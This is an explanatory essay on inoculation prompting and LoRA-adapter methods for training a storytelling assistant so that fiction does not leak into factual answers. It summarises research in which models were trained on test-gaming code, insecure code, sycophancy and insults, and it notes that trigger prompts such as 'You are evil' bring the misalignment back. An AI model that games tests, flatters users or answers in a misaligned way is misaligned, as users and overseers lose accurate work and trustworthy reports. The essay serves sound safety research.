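In one experiment, researchers trained a Qwen base model on programs that cheated by working only for the test case in the prompt. When the training prompts asked for this kind of cheating, a method called inoculation, the model cheated less afterwards than one trained without the request. With two of the four requests they tried, it wrote correct programs more often than before the training. Inoculation also reduced flattery in a mathematics task and insults in replies to Reddit posts.

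Tan and colleagues added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training data containing insecure code, cheating or odd artistic tastes. Emergent misalignment fell substantially in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow habits in the data.

Another of their experiments is closer to training on a mixture of stories and facts. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths solutions, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered unrelated prompts in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French. Labelling only the French half had the opposite effect. If the same holds for fiction, a developer could label the fables and leave the literal answers unlabelled, and the model would answer literally by default. However, a language is easier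 to recognise than a fable, and changing an answer's language doesn't make it false.

### What happened with a playful style

Wichers and colleagues also tested playfulness, which is closer to imaginative writing than code or bad advice are. They had GPT-4.1 mini write answers that each showed two traits, then trained a copy of the model on those answers.

In the first test, the training answers were playful and brief, and the training prompts asked for brevity. The trained model became almost as playful as ordinary training would have made it, but hardly any briefer. In the second test, the answers were empathetic and playful, and the prompts asked for playfulness. The model did not become playful, but it also failed to learn empathy. The team's explanation is that playful answers also tend to be empathetic, so asking for playfulness partly asked for empathy too.

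If a developer labels training examples as imaginative, the model might show qualities that often accompany imagination, such as warmth or vivid description, only when it is telling a story.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, give another reason why this can happen. A model can tie everything in the training answers to any sentence that always appears in the prompt, even an irrelevant one. In one test, they trained a Qwen model on answers that were both playful and in French. Using the same request for playfulness in every training prompt suppressed both traits when the request was later removed. When they used thousands of rewordings of the request instead, most of the French returned and the playfulness rose only slightly.

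They saw a similar result when they wanted a model to learn a poetic style but not a sceptical one. But in most of their other experiments, rewording also brought back much of the unwanted trait. They ran each condition only once, so small differences may be due to chance. A fixed label probably gives the strongest protection, and a developer can accept its side effects if the software always adds the label for stories. Users' requests vary, as the rewordings did, so training on them may let more fiction into ordinary answers.

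### Prompts that bring the trait back

An inoculated model still has the trait. Tan and colleagues found that the prompts "You are evil" and "You write secure code" both brought misalignment back in models trained on insecure code. The developer of a storytelling assistant wants the trait to come back, but only when a user asks for fiction.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* used a varied set of prompts to look for accidental triggers of a trained trait, writing in capital letters. The prompts included the original training request, instructions to write in the style of an announcement, instructions not to use capitals, and no instruction. A similar test for a storytelling model might add "Explain this gently to a child" or "Please avoid metaphors" to factual questions.

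Training on clean examples under ordinary prompts may reduce these accidents. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) calls this stratified inoculation. The method keeps the request for the unwanted trait in the prompts for the mixed examples and trains on a clean subset without that request. In one version, the prompts for the mixed examples contain the correct password and those for the clean examples contain wrong ones, so the model learns that only the correct password should change its behaviour.

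Stratified inoculation still leaves a label that a user can type. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that when users typed it, 12 to 32 per cent of answers were misaligned in the main tests. The paper instead replaces the label with a new token whose meaning the model learns in training. Typing the English label then produced misaligned answers at most 8 per cent of the time, and in one case the rate fell from 32 to 0.1 per cent. But an OLMo model trained with the new token showed the wanted trait less often, in 15 to 49 per cent of its answers, compared with about 50 per cent under stratified inoculation.

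A storytelling app could add such a token, unseen by the user, when the user presses a button for creative mode. An ordinary question that happened to mention stories or dreams would then be less likely to turn that mode on.

Suppressing fiction also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* describes models trained on maths problems to stop them from endorsing users' false claims, but inoculation rarely led them to correct the claim and give the right answer. A model that has stopped answering factual questions with fables could still give an evasive or wrong answer in plain prose, so counting fables would overstate the method's success.

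### Keeping the fiction in a separate update

LoRA offers a more complete separation, because a developer can put a switch, s, in front of the addition it learns:

W₀x + s × BAx

The model uses its fiction training when s is 1 and reverts to the original assistant when s is 0. Setting s to 0 would be one way to build the Factual Mode that Pilcher and Tütüncü proposed for PIP.

The risk moves to whatever sets the switch. If a program sorts requests automatically, then

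overall spillover = share of factual questions sent to creative mode × spillover in creative mode

Suppose the fiction-trained model's error rate on factual questions is 9 percentage points higher than the original model's, and the program that chooses between them wrongly sends it 5 per cent of those questions. The overall error rate on factual questions then rises by 0.45 points. But if the app stays in creative mode for a whole conversation, the error rate on factual questions in that conversation rises by the full 9 points.

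Switching back to the original model also leaves the earlier surreal answers in the conversation, so the model may continue in the same voice. A developer could start a new conversation for factual questions, but users would lose the context of their earlier discussion.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, used separate LoRA updates for a related purpose. Their method has three steps:

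1. Train one LoRA update on examples of the unwanted trait alone.
2. Freeze this update and attach it to the model, then train a second update on data that contain both wanted and unwanted traits.
3. Remove the first update and keep the second.

The first update already produces the unwanted trait, which reduces the pressure on the second to learn it. Nine experiments tested this method, with poetic style among the unwanted traits. On average, the method suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than inoculation prompting did, but it also preserved less of the wanted ones. The margins of error were wide, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

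The difference was clearer for accidental triggers. In three experiments where inoculation prompting had created them, the simplest version of the method created none. Riché and colleagues checked prompts that denied the trait, shared keywords with the training request or mentioned the subject of the training data. When they replaced the first update with random numbers of the same overall size, the protection disappeared, so it came from the update's learned values, not from attaching an extra update.

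A storytelling developer could adapt this by keeping the first update. The developer would train the first update to produce fiction and metaphor, and the second on a mixture of stories and good explanations, so that the second picked up clear writing but little of the fiction. The app would load both updates for a story and only the second for a factual question. Riché and colleagues always removed the first update before testing, so they did not show how well the two updates work together.

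### Training a metaphor-loving assistant

A developer who wants one model to handle both kinds of request could combine a label with literal examples. For the supernova, the training data might look like this.

| Creative label | User's request | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| On | "Describe the taste of a supernova." | A surreal image |
| On | "Seriously, what is a supernova?" | A literal explanation |
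| Off | "What is a supernova?" | A literal explanation |
| Off | "Explain a supernova as a bedtime story." | A story with the facts right |

The second row addresses a weakness in the toy model, where the label made fictional answers to factual questions more likely. A developer who wants the assistant to always stay in character would leave that row out. The last row covers borderline requests, which were still a problem in the toy model after training on literal answers.

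The literal answers should come from the assistant as it was before training on fiction and metaphor. Shi, Kou and Zhou found that models lost far less ability when they trained on their own earlier answers, and these answers are also less likely to introduce unfamiliar facts. For further protection, a developer could use Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation on the factual examples. In reinforcement learning, a gate like HARPO's could withhold the reward for good writing when an answer to a factual question contains something made up.

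Labels can also get lost after training, as may have happened with OpenAI's goblins. A developer who uses a storytelling model's answers to train another model should keep the creative label on them. Otherwise, the new model will learn them as ordinary replies.

The experiments on these methods leave several combinations untested on fiction:

- a document tag on novels or short stories, with and without grafting;
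- a fixed creative label combined with literal answers, tested on factual questions with the label both on and off;
- a private token for creative mode, tested on questions that mention stories or dreams;
- a separate LoRA update for fiction, switched off in the middle of a conversation;
- a fiction update and a second update for explanations, loaded together for stories.

The first comparison to run would train four copies of the same assistant on the same stories: one without a label, one with a label, one with a label and literal answers, and one with the fiction in a separate update. Each copy needs its own matched control, because a label or a low learning rate can also reduce the general damage from fine-tuning. For the separate update, the factual questions should follow a story in the same conversation, because a fresh conversation with the update switched off would only retest the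 original assistant.
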